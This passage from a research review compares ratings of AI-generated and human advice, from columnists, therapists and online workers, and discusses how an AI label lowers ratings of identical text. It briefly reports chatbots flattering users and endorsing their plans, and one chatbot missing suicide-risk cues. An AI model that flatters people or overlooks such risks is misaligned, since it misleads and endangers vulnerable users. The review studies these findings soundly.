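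Howe and colleagues suggest that people might have been more willing to take their own dilemmas to ChatGPT if they had known which reply it wrote. Participants were also rating advice given to someone else, and a person may think a chatbot handled the marine biologist's problem well but still not want one handling a quarrel in her own family.

### How strongly people prefer a human

*Me vs. the machine?* (Osborne and Bailey, 2025) measured people's preferences on a slider, where 0 meant strongly preferring advice from an AI, 50 meant no preference, and 100 meant strongly preferring advice from a human. The slider shows how strongly people feel, whereas a choice between two options counts somebody who slightly prefers a human the same as somebody who would never ask a machine.

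Their 283 participants averaged 80.6 for dating and relationships, the highest of ten topics. Personal development came next, at 70.6. Careers, law, health and money all fell between 63 and 66, and cooking was at 54.4. Technology and software, at 46.1, was the only topic on which participants leaned towards AI. People are therefore most reluctant to take advice from an AI about problems that involve other people, and much less reluctant about cooking.

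Osborne and Bailey used dating for their other four studies. They asked 95 online workers, and ChatGPT, to advise a friend who found it hard to be authentic when dating. In Study 2, 168 other people rated ChatGPT's reply and one worker's reply, chosen at random, without knowing the source of either. In Study 3, 527 people rated ChatGPT's reply alone, after reading that it came either from ChatGPT or from another online worker. In Studies 4 and 5, participants rated it alongside advice that they had written themselves. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

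| Advice and what participants knew or believed about it | Effective | High quality | Authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: ChatGPT's, source hidden | 5.89 | 6.02 | 6.01 |
| Study 2: an online worker's, source hidden | 5.23 | 4.98 | 5.62 |
| Study 3: ChatGPT's, presented as a worker's | 5.85 | 5.74 | 5.78 |
| Study 3: ChatGPT's, presented as ChatGPT's | 5.30 | 5.41 | 5.02 |
| Study 4: ChatGPT's, presented as ChatGPT's | 5.62 | 5.60 | 5.25 |
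| Study 4: the participant's own | 5.65 | 5.47 | 6.31 |
| Study 5: ChatGPT's, presented as a worker's | 5.84 | 6.01 | 5.94 |
| Study 5: the participant's own | 5.55 | 5.34 | 6.33 |

ChatGPT's reply scored higher than the workers' replies on all three ratings when the source was hidden. Its lead was largest on quality (*d* = 0.54) and smallest on authenticity (*d* = 0.22). Osborne and Bailey found the same pattern when they repeated the study with replies from Claude and from Google's Gemini.

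The workers were a weaker comparison group than professional columnists, since they were writing a few sentences for a small payment. Some may also have used a chatbot. Osborne and Bailey print one worker's reply as an example. It advises the friend to "prioritize genuine communication" and reads much like a chatbot's prose.

### What changes when readers know it is ChatGPT

In Study 3, participants rated the same reply lower when they thought ChatGPT had written it, with the largest difference in authenticity (*d* = 0.59), followed by effectiveness (*d* = 0.45) and quality (*d* = 0.30). They were also less willing to recommend the advice to someone in a similar situation (5.32 vs. 5.72).

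Subtracting this label penalty from ChatGPT's content advantage in Study 2 gives a rough estimate of how an honestly labelled reply would compare with the workers' replies. On quality, the advantage was about one point and the penalty only a third of a point, so ChatGPT should stay well ahead. On effectiveness, the advantage was about two-thirds of a point and the penalty just over half a point, so it should be slightly ahead. On authenticity, the advantage was 0.4 points and the penalty 0.76, which would put it behind. The estimate is rough because the two studies drew on different groups of people, and only Study 2 had them rate two replies each.

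In Study 4, 364 participants compared their own advice with advice labelled as ChatGPT's. They rated the two about equally for effectiveness and quality, but thought their own far more authentic (*d* = 0.72). In Study 5, another 380 people made the same comparison but believed that a fellow worker had written ChatGPT's reply. They rated it above their own for effectiveness (*d* = 0.25) and quality (*d* = 0.47). The article's text swaps these two effect sizes, but its table agrees with the averages. Participants still found their own advice more authentic, though by a smaller margin (*d* = 0.32).

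People therefore admitted that a supposed stranger had given better advice than they had, but did not admit the same of ChatGPT. This may be because they hold a machine's advice to a stricter standard. Osborne and Bailey suspect that people feel threatened by something nonhuman that writes like a human, but did not test this.

Task order also made some difference in Study 4. Participants who read ChatGPT's advice before writing their own rated their own as less authentic (6.18 against 6.45), possibly because the comparison made them doubt themselves. Those who wrote first rated ChatGPT's advice higher in quality (5.74 against 5.46), perhaps because they had just found the task hard. The difference in quality was barely statistically significant and was one of six comparisons, so it could easily be chance. Neither effect appeared in Study 5, where participants thought the advice came from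 a person.

The main weakness is that Studies 2 to 5 all rest on a single four-sentence reply from ChatGPT. The request for advice also contained the word "authentic", which may have drawn attention to authenticity. Osborne and Bailey partly addressed this by repeating Study 4 with a question about personal development that left the word out, and the key results held. Howe and colleagues' surveys, which used fifty dilemmas, are still a much safer basis for comparing ChatGPT's advice with people's in general.

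### Ethical advice, before and after reading it

Howe and colleagues left open whether people would still favour humans after reading a reply they knew was ChatGPT's. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, came close to testing this. They used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. All had appeared after GPT-4's release, so Appiah's answers could not have been in its training data. The researchers also gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example, so that their styles would not differ greatly.

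In a pilot study, an online sample, a group of MBA students and an expert panel of academics and clergy judged the advice without knowing who wrote it. Participants who scored replies one at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful, but those who chose between the two picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. GPT-4's share was 59.6% in the online sample, 55.5% among the experts and 51.3% among the students, and only the online sample's figure was clearly above half.

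The gap between these two results also affects how to interpret Howe and colleagues' surveys. Forced choices show how often people prefer one reply, but not by how much, so a clear majority can reflect a small difference in quality.

For the main experiment, Meincke and colleagues randomly divided 642 people into three groups, and each person considered five dilemmas:

- One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4% of cases.
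- Another group read both pieces of advice, correctly labelled, and said which was more useful. They chose the AI's in 46.8% of cases.
- The remaining group read the same advice without labels. They chose the AI's in 53.7% of cases.

The AI's majority in the blind comparison is much smaller than the roughly three-quarters that ChatGPT won against a range of columnists. Appiah may be a stronger opponent than most columnists, and GPT-4's imitation of his style may have removed some of what readers like about ChatGPT. The experiments also asked different questions, and "more useful to the reader" is narrower than "better". The preference for a human also looks weaker here, since readers of labelled advice were almost evenly divided. In both respects the experiment is a partial exception to the split Howe and colleagues found.

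The AI's share was 27.4% when people who had seen no advice said whom they wanted to hear from, and 46.8% when people who had read the advice judged which text was more useful. As Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, an unknown part of that rise comes from the change of question, so it can't all be credited to reading good advice from an AI. Someone could find the AI's advice more useful and still want a human next time, and the answers to those two questions were far apart among Howe and colleagues' participants.

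Comparing labelled with unlabelled advice avoids this problem, since the question and the texts were the same. The labels lowered the AI's share by seven percentage points. Without labels, the AI had a small lead in ratings of usefulness, which could have been chance, but with them Appiah had a clear lead of 0.28 points on a seven-point scale.

On four of the 20 dilemmas, the AI's share was lower among people who had read the advice than among those who had not. These dilemmas were less emotional than the others. One was about moving unattended beach gear, and another was about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. Appiah said plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. Perhaps readers prefer a straight answer unless a relationship is at stake, when they like to hear every side, but four dilemmas are too few to establish that.

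### How far the results hold for newer models

Howe and colleagues and Meincke and colleagues both used GPT-4, so even the experiment published in 2026 tested a model from 2023. Osborne and Bailey do not say which version of ChatGPT wrote their reply. The version can matter, since GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, did poorly at social advice. According to The Conversation, its replies often showed a good understanding of the situation but offered solutions too quickly and neglected the person's feelings.

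Models released since then have kept the advantage. Meincke and colleagues cite research in which readers rated ethical advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, above that of The Ethicist. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5 on 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum for people who want more self-discipline. They compared the models' advice with the comments that got the most votes from forum members. The raters were 161 people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches.

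The raters, who did not know the sources, scored both models above the best human comments for effectiveness, clarity, support and fit to the person's situation. They also ranked both models higher overall, and the models' lead grew when raters considered which advice would do the most good over several months. Raters scored GPT-5, the more capable model, slightly lower than GPT-4o on almost everything, though they also thought it less eager to please.

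These raters could often tell which replies came from an AI. They wrongly flagged about one in five human comments as AI-written, but flagged the models' replies far more often. Howe and colleagues' finding that readers cannot tell the difference may therefore no longer hold, at least for readers who see several replies from each source. The ratings were also only partly blind. Since raters still preferred the models' replies, recognising an AI's style apparently puts people off less than the label penalty might suggest.

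Kumar and colleagues also had an AI polish the human comments, and 49 new raters compared the results with polished versions of GPT-4o's replies. The raters most often ranked the polished human comments best overall. This suggests that an AI's advantage lies partly in presentation, which it can add to other people's advice. However, polishing lengthened the human comments from an average of 113 words to 317. When the AI instead made edits based on raters' earlier suggestions and kept the comments to about 120 words, they ranked last. Length may therefore explain much of the polished comments' success, although it could not explain the result in Howe and colleagues' second survey.

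*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.5, the newest model in these comparisons, in live text chats. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after discussing it with either ChatGPT or another participant. The researchers truthfully told everyone which kind of adviser they had. People still rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy than human advisers (*d* = 0.92) and its advice as higher in quality (*d* = 0.89). Both differences are large, and in the opposite direction to the result for labelled advice from GPT-4 and Appiah.

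The human advisers probably account for much of that. They were anonymous participants who typed an average of 65 words per conversation, while ChatGPT wrote 525. ChatGPT also endorsed what people were planning to do far more often, in 87% of chats compared with 47% for the human advisers. Only 64% of those who talked to a human believed they had, though the main results were the same for this group alone. The higher ratings made no detectable difference to how much people gave away. Dividing a prize is also very different from a quarrel between friends, so the experiment is better evidence about labelled advice in general than about personal troubles.

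It is hard to say whether AI's advantage has grown, because no study has repeated Howe and colleagues' surveys with these newer models and the same columnists, and the human advisers have varied too much between studies, from professional writers to forum members to strangers in a chat window. None of the studies compared AI with friends or relatives. The nearest evidence is the British poll that Christian Daily International covered, in which AI did well against family and friends, but only among people who had already chosen to use it for personal guidance.

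People have continued to say they prefer a human since GPT-4. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) reports this preference along with higher ratings for ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama than for licensed therapists. But most of these studies ask people about their preference only once, often just after they have read a single reply. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship topics with a chatbot on five consecutive days, for 15 to 20 minutes at a time. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. The study also found that seeking advice from an AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from humans.

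The preference may also depend on how the AI behaves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment that assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI discussed personal topics with it. Compared with the neutral AI, the flattering one narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to ask an AI for advice and how inclined they were to ask close friends and family. The effect was small, at 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.19), but it appeared early and lasted throughout. It was associated with feeling understood by the AI, but not with feeling more certain about what to do.

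## Replies by therapists and other professionals set against AI replies

When readers don't know who wrote a reply, they tend to rate ChatGPT's replies at least as highly as therapists', even though therapists ought to be harder to beat than advice columnists or strangers from an online panel. Most of this evidence comes from single written replies, and the raters are seldom clients.

### Thirteen therapists and ChatGPT

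Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, had 13 professionals compete with ChatGPT (GPT-4) in replying to 18 short invented scenes from couple therapy. Most of the professionals were clinical psychologists, and nine had a background in couple therapy. They knew they were competing with ChatGPT. Each replied to nine scenes, and their colleagues voted for the best reply to each, so the study compared ChatGPT's replies with the professionals' strongest ones.

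ChatGPT also had help, because the researchers chose the best of its several replies and their prompt described five ingredients of good therapy, including empathy and a good working relationship. Readers later rated the replies on much the same qualities, so the prompt described fairly precisely what would score well.

The raters were 830 members of the American public, 18% of whom had been in couple therapy. For each scene, they read either the therapist's reply or ChatGPT's, assigned at random, then rated it and guessed who had written it. They recognised 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's, where guessing would give 50%. Recognition of the therapist's reply varied widely between scenes, and was 78% in one but 33% in another. Raters apparently shared ideas about what a therapist sounds like, and those ideas were often wrong.

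ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.7 out of 35, against 26.1 for the therapists', a difference of about a third of a point on each of the five seven-point questions. The paper reports an effect of *d* = 1.63, which would be very large, but this is almost exactly the raw difference in points. The researchers probably did not divide that difference by a standard deviation, so the true *d* is likely to be much smaller.

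ChatGPT's replies were also nearly twice as long. Hatch and colleagues used software to score the replies for empathy, and ChatGPT led by *d* = 0.75. After they accounted for length and the kinds of words used, the lead shrank to 0.25 and was no longer distinguishable from chance. The analysis covered only 36 replies, too few to show how much of the lead came from length.

Ratings varied much more with who readers thought had written a reply than with who actually had:

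| Average rating out of 35 | Reader guessed a therapist | Reader guessed ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist's reply | 28.8 | 22.7 |
| ChatGPT's reply | 30.0 | 25.5 |

ChatGPT's replies scored higher in both columns, but replies that readers credited to a therapist scored about five points higher overall than those they credited to ChatGPT. Hatch and colleagues suggest that people may be averse to ChatGPT acting as a therapist. However, the readers were guessing who wrote each reply, and the researchers looked at these guesses only after noticing the pattern in the data. Someone who found a reply cold might have marked it down and also concluded that a machine wrote it, so the table can't show how much a belief about the author changes a rating.

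### Other experts, and therapists as judges

Laura Vowels, a psychologist who also worked on the competition, had earlier tested chatbots as relationship counsellors. In two studies, readers found chatbots' replies to questions about relationships more helpful and empathic than replies by relationship experts. In a third, relationship therapists rated single counselling sessions with a chatbot highly for empathy, active listening and exploring the problem. Hatch and colleagues report that only two of the five therapists guessed that an AI had run the sessions. This shows that the sessions could pass as competent, but not that they were better than a human's. Vowels also found that the chatbots repeated themselves and did not assess risk adequately.

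In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated replies to real questions from an online forum. The public, who were not told the sources, rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama higher than those from the forum's therapists for clarity, support, respect and overall appeal. The 23 therapists also tended to rate the chatbots' replies higher, but many of the differences were not statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

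These raters were much better at telling human replies from AI replies. They correctly identified both replies to a question about 45% to 60% of the time, compared with the 16% the researchers calculate for chance. Seeing a human reply and an AI reply to the same question probably made the difference in style easier to spot. Their ratings did not clearly depend on whether they could tell the replies apart.

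The human replies were public forum posts, written by people who did not know that anyone would compare their replies with a chatbot's. They are therefore a weaker test of therapists' abilities than the competition entries, even though the questions were real.

### Young people and the professionals who answer them

Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026), in *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, compared how pupils and professionals rated human and AI answers. They took 36 questions that young people had sent to a Norwegian government advice service, along with the answers its professionals had given, and had GPT-4 answer the same questions. Then 31 professionals who worked for the service and 123 pupils aged 16 to 20 each rated two pairs of answers with the sources hidden.

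Pupils rated ChatGPT's answers higher for relevance and usefulness. Its small leads in clarity and in acknowledging feelings were not reliable. The professionals rated the two sources about equally. Asked which answers they would recommend, the groups responded as follows:

| | Pupils | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended ChatGPT's answers | 52% | 42% |
| Recommended the professionals' answers | 19% | 35% |
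| No preference, or one of each | 29% | 23% |

More of the professionals recommended ChatGPT's answers than their own service's. Their recommendations did not differ from the young people's by more than chance might produce, but 31 professionals are too few to detect a moderate difference.

The groups did give different reasons. In their comments, 43% of pupils praised ChatGPT's answers for concrete, practical advice, while 5% praised the professionals' answers for this. The professionals more often mentioned warmth, and some objected that ChatGPT was too factual or brought up diagnoses. Their service's guidelines for replying may have influenced what they considered a good answer.

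The pupils were close in age to the people who had asked the questions, but they were rating replies to someone else. To protect the pupils, the researchers left out questions about suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and sexual abuse. Preferences may change when the subject is more serious. In an earlier study that Skjuve and colleagues describe, young people preferred an adult mentor's advice about suicidal thoughts but an AI's advice on less sensitive topics.

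### Therapy transcripts and the believed therapist

A transcript shows more of therapy than a single reply does. Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain asked 84 graduate students of clinical psychology to rate excerpts from three real therapy sessions and three conversations generated by a version of ChatGPT, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine*. All the students had done a clinical internship of three to six months. They rated the excerpts for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness, in three rounds:

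- With the sources hidden, the AI's transcripts scored higher on all three qualities.
- With the labels swapped, so that the AI's words appeared to be a human's and the human's an AI's, the transcripts with the human label scored higher.
- With the true sources revealed, the human therapists' transcripts scored higher on all three.

The AI label evidently lowered these students' ratings more than the AI content raised them, so they rated an honestly labelled AI transcript below a human one. Unlike in the couple-therapy competition, the researchers controlled what the raters believed about authorship, so the students were not simply guessing that a human had written the transcripts they liked.

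The experiment still has weaknesses. The same students apparently rated the same six transcripts in a fixed order, so by the last round they knew the earlier labels were false. They might have guessed what the researchers were studying, or wanted to correct their earlier praise for an AI. As future therapists, they also had a professional interest in the result.

In an earlier study, Jain, Pareek and Carlbring found that revealing the sources raised ratings of human replies (*d* = 0.42 to 0.57) but hardly changed those of AI replies. The apparent penalty for AI could therefore come partly from people giving higher ratings to replies they know are human. In the later experiment, though, the human transcripts also got lower ratings when the students thought an AI had produced them.

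Experience with therapy may matter more when raters can read a whole session. *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy* used 103 practice sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The therapists were humans or chatbots, and AI played all the clients. Without being told which therapists were AI, raters with relevant skills could reliably identify them and disliked them. Unskilled raters could not reliably identify them. The AI therapists used more words, took fewer turns and were more positive than the human therapists.

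This is the clearest case here of trained raters disliking an AI therapist that was not labeled as AI. Vowels's five therapists, by contrast, gave high marks, perhaps because the chatbots, the instructions or the raters' standards were different. Clinicians do not consistently prefer humans when the source is hidden, but an AI seems to produce a well-written paragraph more easily than a session that satisfies an experienced judge.

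### Which therapist people say they want

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, 76% of participants from the public said they would prefer a human therapist for their own mental health questions. About 16% had no preference, 9% moderately preferred an AI, and none strongly preferred one. The same people had just rated the AI's replies higher, so the split between ratings and preference that Howe and colleagues found with advice columnists also appears with therapists.

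But more than 40% of them said they were likely to use an AI for such questions. Some may use it when a therapist is too expensive or fully booked. AI will look less acceptable in a survey where people must choose between it and a therapist than in one where they only say whether they would use it at all.

The therapists were more reluctant. About a quarter would recommend an AI to patients for general information on mental health. But only 4% were at least somewhat likely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in therapy, and 70% were extremely unlikely to. They mostly worried that the information might be wrong or harmful.

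Interviews suggest what people think an AI would lack. In *Students' Perspectives on Digital Psychotherapy*, 16 of 20 students stressed the value of human interaction, although a few liked the idea of getting help at any hour from something that would not judge them. Most of the patients interviewed for *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health* found AI therapy unacceptable with no human involved, but many were open to using it alongside a therapist. Questions that offer only a human or an AI leave out this option.

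### How few of the raters are clients

Few studies involve people in treatment, and most of those do not compare a chatbot with a therapist. In *Patients prefer human psychiatrists over chatbots*, Arbanas, Periša and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 psychiatric outpatients in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. The patients asked ChatGPT the same questions about their disorder and medication that they had asked their psychiatrist. On a five-point scale, their average satisfaction with the answers about their disorder was 4.67 for the psychiatrist and 3.66 for ChatGPT.

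This result is the opposite of what most of the blind ratings show, and the gap is large. But the patients knew the source, and they already had a relationship with their psychiatrist but consulted the chatbot only once. They may also have been reluctant to criticise the clinic that was treating them. The result could reflect better answers, loyalty, familiarity or all of these.

Almost half of the patients found it easier to ask their psychiatrist a question, while about one in eight found it easier to ask ChatGPT. These patients had already found a psychiatrist they could talk to, whereas people who fear judgement may confide in a machine more readily. In *AI in Psychiatry* (Arbanas, Badurina and colleagues, 2026), patients name the lack of personal contact as the main disadvantage of chatbots. That paper gives the same average ratings, so it appears to draw on the same survey.

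The raters in the comparisons between professionals and AI were:

| Study | Who rated | What they rated |
|---|---|---|
| Hatch and colleagues | 830 members of the public | Replies to invented couples |
| Vowels | Readers | Replies to relationship questions |
| *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* | 150 members of the public, 23 therapists | Replies to other people's questions |
| Skjuve and colleagues | 123 pupils, 31 professionals | Replies to other people's questions |
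| Pareek and Jain | 84 clinical psychology students | Excerpts from therapy conversations |
| Arbanas and colleagues | 89 psychiatric outpatients | Answers to their own questions |

The last row is the only one in which patients rated their own clinician, and the only one in which raters always knew the source. None of these studies had clients rate replies to their own problems without knowing whether a therapist or an AI had written them.

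Other studies involve people with troubles of their own but have no human therapist for comparison. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. They rated it 4.33 out of 5 for empathy and 4.59 for not making them feel judged, but many found it somewhat repetitive.

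Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025), in *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, surveyed 527 people who had signed up for Clare, an AI that offers mental health support by voice. More than a third said they wanted to avoid embarrassment. The respondents had already chosen an AI, so we can infer little from their favourable attitudes about what most clients would choose. Hlynsson, Vernmark and colleagues (September 2026), in *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment*, still described patients' experience of AI therapy tools as under-researched. They interviewed 11 patients for their own study.

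### What a written reply leaves out

Therapists ask many questions, and a single reply gives them no chance to use the answers. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, had 17 therapists and several chatbots respond to the same two series of messages, one about a relationship and the other about depression and suicidal thoughts. The averages were:

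| | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Times they asked the person to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words | 393 | 1,415 |

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her brother asks whether she should apologise. A chatbot might reassure her and suggest three ways to begin, while a therapist might ask what she had hoped he would say. Someone who only reads the two replies could reasonably rate the chatbot's as more helpful, because the therapist's question becomes useful only once she answers it. Even in Scholich and colleagues' study, the next message was the same whatever the therapist asked.

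Chatbots' tendency to ask too few questions can change. The prompt for Amanda, the relationship chatbot, required it to ask one question at a time and to give no advice until at least ten exchanges had passed. The chatbots in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently without such instructions.

A vignette also leaves out any history between client and therapist. A therapist who has known the woman for a year may remember that she always blames herself after a quarrel, or notice that her account of her brother has changed. A chatbot that stores earlier conversations might pick up some of this, but comparing replies to a stranger's paragraph cannot test whether either would. It also cannot show how a therapist uses silence. If the therapist pauses after the woman repeats her cruel remark, she might explain why she said it, whereas a chatbot normally answers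 each message at once.

In *Robot vs. Therapist*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, an expert warns that AI systems tend to affirm people's feelings when a therapist would often challenge them. People may give a challenging reply a low rating at the time because they don't want to hear it, even if it proves useful later, but a low rating is not evidence that a reply was useful.

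Therapists also have a professional responsibility for what happens after they reply. If the woman hinted that she might hurt herself, a therapist would have to find out more and perhaps arrange help. Researchers who read the conversations with Amanda identified three possible safety concerns, even though they had screened out people who reported recent suicidal thoughts. The chatbot explored only one of these concerns, and it did not follow up when someone wrote that they felt "like just giving up". Readers who rate a reply for warmth may not notice such an omission. *What ChatGPT Gets Wrong About Therapy* (2026), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, raises the further question of who is responsible when a chatbot takes on a therapist's role.

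The working relationship between therapist and client is the hardest part of therapy to reproduce in a vignette. Psychologists call it the working alliance, which combines a personal bond with agreement on goals and how to reach them. People can report something similar with an AI. Clare's users rated their alliance with it at 3.76 out of 5 within three to five days, and Amanda's users gave an average rating of 4.75 out of 6 after one conversation. But a relationship with a therapist also has to last through missed appointments, misunderstandings and advice that did not work, and ratings from the first few days cannot show how a chatbot would compare.

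## How an AI label changes the rating of the same words

Researchers can measure the content advantage and the label penalty in one experiment by showing readers replies from either a human or an AI, and telling some readers the truth about the author and others the opposite. This produces four groups of readers. If researchers assign readers to these groups at random, differences between the groups' ratings must come from the text, the label or a combination of the two.

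### The arithmetic of author and label

Write r(AI, human) for the average rating of replies that an AI wrote but that readers believe a human wrote, with the true author first and the stated author second. Then

r(AI, AI) − r(human, human) = [r(AI, human) − r(human, human)] − [r(AI, human) − r(AI, AI)].

The left side compares an AI reply labeled as AI with a human reply labeled as human. On the right, the first bracket is the content advantage, measured with both texts labeled as human, and the second is the label penalty on the AI's text. The equation holds for any ratings because r(AI, human) appears in both brackets and cancels out.

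Outside the laboratory, r(AI, human) is the rating people give a message that someone had ChatGPT write and then sent as their own. If the woman who quarrelled with her brother got such a message from her friend, she would be rating the AI's words under her friend's name.

One can also split the same gap using the other false label, as the content advantage with an AI label on both texts minus the label penalty on the human's text. These two parts match those in the first split only if the AI label lowers the ratings of both texts equally. Statisticians call an unequal effect an interaction.

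### Feeling heard by Bing Chat

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, used this design with people rating replies to their own problems. cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page on experiments and statistics, describes the procedure and re-analyses the public data. Participants recorded themselves describing a complicated situation they were dealing with. Either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another online participant then wrote a reply meant to make them feel understood, and the researchers kept the two kinds of reply to a similar length. The original participants came back to read the reply, which was labelled as written by Bing Chat or by another person. They rated how heard it made them feel on six statements, such as "This response makes me feel understood".

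The course page prints the average for each author and each label, along with the differences between the four groups. For the 455 people in the data, these figures imply the following averages on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Feeling heard | Labelled as a human's | Labelled as Bing Chat's |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's reply | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| A person's reply | 5.5 | 4.8 |

AI replies gained 0.6 points from their content (6.1 against 5.5) and lost 0.7 when labelled as AI (6.1 against 5.4). Openly AI replies therefore scored 0.1 below openly human ones (5.4 against 5.5), a tiny difference (*d* = −0.08) that could easily be chance. The data show a tie, although Kleinert and colleagues describe the AI's lead in this experiment as "reversed" once people knew the source.

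The AI label also lowered the rating of a person's reply by 0.7 points, the same drop as for Bing Chat's. The label therefore evidently did more than alert readers to something mechanical in Bing Chat's prose.

How much the label mattered depended on the question:

| What participants rated | Lead of Bing Chat's text | Cost of the AI label | Openly AI against openly human (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
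| How accurately the reply captured what they said | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Feeling heard | 0.57 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| How well the responder understood them | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Connection to the responder | 0.64 | 0.93 | −0.17 |

The AI label lowered ratings least when the question was about the text and most when it was about the responder. If people disliked machines in general, the label should lower all their ratings by about the same amount. If they had only concluded that a chatbot cannot connect with anyone, the label should not change their ratings of accuracy, since a summary is equally accurate whoever wrote it. The results fall between these two patterns. Some of the drop looks like bias, but most of the drop in connection ratings may be a reasonable response to learning that the responder was not a person.

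The AI label lowered ratings less among people who liked Bing Chat. Among those with a neutral attitude, it lowered ratings of feeling heard by 0.90 points, and each additional point of liking reduced that effect by about 0.41. On a liking scale that seems to run from −3 to 3, the effect would disappear at a little over 2. However, the order of the data suggests that participants gave their attitudes after reading the reply, so receiving a comforting message from Bing Chat may have made some of them like it more.

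Other results from the experiment may partly explain why Bing Chat's text did well. In a follow-up, other people rated its replies higher than the human ones for emotional support (5.76 against 4.64) but lower for practical help (3.28 against 4.31). For example, one participant was in a dispute with a colleague who kept leaving a lottery machine uncleared. Bing Chat wrote that this must be infuriating and ended, "You deserve better," but it suggested nothing to do about the machine. Bing Chat was also somewhat better than the human responders at estimating how sad, afraid or disgusted the participants had said they were, though no better at estimating their anger.

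The human responders were ordinary participants with no training in support. More skilled responders might have matched the AI's replies in content, and the replies labeled as AI would then have been rated lower than the human ones by the full label penalty.

### AI replies under a human name

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an AI label alone lowers a reply's rating. In nine studies with 6,282 people, an AI wrote every reply, and the researchers varied only whether they labelled it as coming from an AI or a human.

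In the basic experiment, participants described a recent emotional experience and then waited 60 seconds. The researchers told them that either an AI or another participant was writing a reply. GPT-4 wrote every reply, under instructions to show understanding, shared feeling and care. The wording varied because each reply addressed the participant's own experience, but random assignment made the two groups' replies similar on average.

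People who believed a human had written the reply found it more empathic (*d* = 0.34) and reported more mutual warmth, energy and trust (*d* = 0.43) than people who believed an AI had written it. According to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, people felt more comforted, validated, happy and understood, and less disturbed, angry, distressed or annoyed, when they thought a human had replied. The results held when the researchers changed the length of the replies, the delay before them and the language model.

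The label most affected ratings of replies that emphasised sharing a feeling or caring about the person. If a chatbot writes "it makes sense that you were hurt by what he said", the woman with the brother can judge for herself whether it does. But to judge "my heart aches for you", she has to decide whether a chatbot can feel that. She learns something different from the same words depending on who wrote them, so valuing them less from an AI would not be inconsistent.

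However, participants rated the replies as empathic under either label, so the AI label made them less comforting but not useless.

#### When people suspect that a human had help

Rubin and colleagues also asked participants how much they thought AI had helped with the supposedly human replies. Nobody had suggested that it had, but participants who suspected more help found the replies less empathic and supportive. Messages without an AI label may therefore also be rated lower when readers suspect AI was involved. In Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warns that if we rely more on AI, "our words risk feeling hollow".

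That claim is stronger than the experiment supports. The researchers did not assign participants to suspect AI use, so some may have concluded that an AI had helped because they found the reply cold or generic. Readers of the therapists' replies in Hatch and colleagues' competition could have reasoned the same way.

#### Does the result replicate?

Zhao (2025) repeated the basic experiment in a Stanford class project, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, using replies written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 272 participants rated replies labeled as human at 9.15 out of 10 for empathy and replies labeled as AI at 8.46. These averages come from the statistical output, which also yields the reported *d* of 0.47, but the text of the write-up gives different averages. The effect is larger than in the original study, although the sample is too small to show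 that the label's effect has grown.

As in Rubin and colleagues' later studies, the AI label clearly lowered ratings of shared feeling and care, but its effect on ratings of understanding could have been due to chance.

Zhao found no significant effect of suspicion when testing whether it mattered more under the human label than under the AI label. Within the human-label group, however, the printed regression implies that participants one standard deviation more suspicious rated the reply about 0.3 points lower, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce. The replication's result on suspicion is therefore closer to that of Rubin and colleagues than its summary suggests.

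Wenger and colleagues consider Rubin and colleagues' work a replication of the label effect that Yin and colleagues found. Osborne and Bailey's readers also rated dating advice lower when it was attributed to ChatGPT. Several research groups have now found evidence of this penalty, using different language models and ratings from both recipients and outside readers.

### Closeness to a partner with an AI label

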